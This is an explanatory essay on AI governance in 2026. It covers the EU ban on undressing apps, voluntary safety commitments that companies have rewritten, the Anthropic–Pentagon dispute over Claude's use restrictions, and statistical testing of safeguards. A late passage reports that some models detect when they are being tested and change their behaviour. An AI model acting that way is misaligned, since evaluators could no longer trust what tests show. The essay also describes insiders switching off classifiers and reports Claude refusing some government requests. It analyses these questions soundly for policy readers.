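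The Commission also sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about undressing apps in their stores, search results and social networks. It makes sense to put pressure on these companies because most people find such apps through a few large companies, which are much easier to locate and fine than the apps' makers.

The ban had achieved little on its first day. According to a Politico report summarised in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge a law, but governments will still have to appoint these authorities however good detection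 software becomes.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced the rules it had. Her doubt about the ban seems justified for X, because the Digital Services Act already required the company to deal with this risk. But the act's duty to assess such risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines, so it did not cover small websites whose only function is to undress people in photographs.

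### Commitments that a company can rewrite

Companies that adopt safeguards can later relax them. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became dangerous faster than it could add safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

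The argument for the change is that if one company pauses while its competitors carry on, the public gets little protection and a less careful company may take the lead. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, which is mostly when competitors are close behind. The same version of the policy introduced the Risk Reports and outside reviews, so the public may learn more about the dangers even though the company promises less. Anthropic similarly gave up its data-retention requirement within three months, when business customers objected.

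The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has the same weakness. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor would be better than companies checking themselves, but a company that ignored the auditor would risk only embarrassment or the president's displeasure.

The EU has the strictest binding law on the most capable models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs in this category. Developers must test the model, including by attacking it. They must also assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The risks include help with weapons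 of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model. The Commission's power to enforce these duties dates from 2 August 2026, as Fattahi noted, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

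The California act makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company can still change them. It may weaken a commitment, much as Anthropic did, if it publishes the revised plan and its reasons within 30 days. European developers and their foreign competitors have less freedom, because the AI Act itself requires them to reduce systemic risks, and that duty stays the same when a company rewrites its policy.

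Even the European duties begin with the company's own assessment of its risks. X had a binding duty to make such an assessment when it wrote three reports that didn't mention Grok. A duty like this achieves more than a promise only if officials read the report, notice what is missing and have the staff to pursue it.

### When the misuser is in charge

Refusals, classifiers and customer checks work only if the developer wants to stop the user. They don't help when the misuser runs the system, a case Dewey raised in 2017. The head of an AI company might use its best model to help seize political power, or a government might take over the company and use its model against the government's critics. These people don't have to steal the weights or find a jailbreak, and computer security won't stop them, because they have authorized access. They can order the staff to switch off the classifiers,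 or use a version of the model without refusal training.

AI can give a novice a power to do harm that he didn't have before, while a ruler or chief executive already has power, and AI might make it so great that nobody could take it back. Progress on preventing misuse by novices can be mistaken for progress on both problems. A company might truthfully report that its models no longer help terrorists while its own leaders gain an enormous advantage over everybody else. Tiered access can add to that advantage, since it reserves the strongest abilities for the developer and those it approves.

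Research also helps here. If the ordinary model reliably refuses to help with a coup, a leader who wants that help needs a version that doesn't refuse. The company can require several people to approve each use of that version and keep records that no single employee can delete. The leader then needs accomplices or leaves witnesses. Without good refusal training, the company would have to put the same restrictions on its everyday model, slowing all its honest work.

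But someone has to write the approval rule, and the leader may be able to change it. The scheme also works only for requests that any employee would recognise as outrageous. A government that uses a model to sort intercepted messages and compile files on dissidents asks for the same translations and summaries as an ordinary office. Its officials may also be acting legally. A court, a legislature or a free press might restrain them, but all of these need to know what the systems can do and who is using them. Rules requiring companies to disclose this would make it harder for a small group to gain a decisive lead in secret.

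### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 a developer and a government disagreed openly about what counted as misuse. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations the company wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and in February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which let the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in department work.

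PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on a conservative site, reports Anthropic's arguments that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. Engineers could eventually answer the first objection by building more reliable models. The second gets stronger as models improve, because better models make surveillance cheaper and more thorough.

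The department worried that commanders couldn't be sure Claude would do a lawful task when they needed it. Claude had refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages describing violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more national-security work, but kept its two restrictions. A disagreement over a sensitive military operation abroad made the department more worried.

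The department can also argue on democratic grounds that voters choose the government, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the armed forces may do. The reply is that "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit wherever Congress hasn't yet written a law for what AI makes possible. For example, buying and analysing huge amounts of data about citizens may be legal mainly because it used to take too many people to be practical.

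The courts have split because the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found one designation unlawful. The law behind it defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as an adversary who may sabotage or subvert government systems, and she concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader law covering anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the working of a system.

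Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the two judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". They held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The panel delayed putting its decision into effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

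The restrictions that the majority treated as a security risk work like any other safeguard. They protect the public or sabotage the customer depending on who has the right to set them, and better refusal training won't settle who has that right.

Anthropic's refusal also binds only Anthropic. The department can buy models from a competitor that accepts its terms, just as a novice refused by one chatbot can try another. An act of Congress against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would bind the department whichever supplier it chose. Congress could instead require suppliers to accept all lawful uses.

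### How a rule and a test depend on each other

A good deal of the work belongs to both engineers and policy experts, who used to be given separate problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, collects research questions that rules depend on. How can an inspector check what data a company trained a model on without seeing its trade secrets? How can a government verify where powerful chips are, or whether a data centre is training a large model? How can outside researchers examine a model closely without risking a leak of its weights? Computer scientists have to answer these questions, but the answers are useful mainly to people who write or enforce rules.

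GovAI's August 2026 report classifies some technical work as governance. It sorts safeguards against extreme misuse into measures that developers apply to the model, such as data filtering; measures they apply when they deploy it, such as monitoring; and governance. The only practice it lists under governance is testing a model before release. Testing is technical work, but GovAI puts it there because the results inform whether to release a model, and with what conditions and safeguards. By that criterion, an experiment that is pure research at a university could count as governance when a company runs it before launching a product.

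The European ban on undressing software needs both kinds of work. A provider must have adequate technical safeguards, and somebody has to find out whether they are adequate. A regulator could hire testers to submit photographs of consenting volunteers, tell the system that the people in them have not consented, and try to get sexual images. If the safeguard fails on a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks all of n attempts is

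(1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. So if testers make 300 attempts and the system blocks every one, the regulator can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of such attempts. On a service that receives 10,000 of these requests a day, a 1% failure rate would still allow up to 100 images a day. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Real users may be more inventive than the testers, in which case even that result would be too optimistic.

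Without a measurement of this sort, the provider decides what "adequate" means. A regulator can use statistics to work out how many attempts it needs to detect a given failure rate, but not to decide whether one image a day is tolerable on a service with millions of users. A legislature or court has to make that judgement, weighing the victims' suffering against the innocent pictures that a stricter filter would block.

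The test also needs rules before it can start. When X could choose what to assess, it left out Grok. Thirty thousand attempts would probably get an ordinary user's account closed, so testers need a legal right of access. The problem is worse for images of children, because if a safeguard fails during the test, the model produces illegal material and the tester may have committed a crime. In November 2025, the British government therefore proposed an exception for authorised testers.

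Rules that rely on tests inherit the tests' faults. Fattahi points out that both voluntary commitments and new regulations depend heavily on evaluations before release, but some models can now detect testing and change their behaviour. Governments that want to approve models before release face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Westword republished a malware researcher's essay on the Trump administration's reported plan for such a review. He thinks it is hard even to define which safety measures would make a model safe to use.

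On the day its ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on what the ban requires. It is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Until the guidelines are final, a developer whose filter blocks 99% of attempts may not know whether that is enough to comply with the law.
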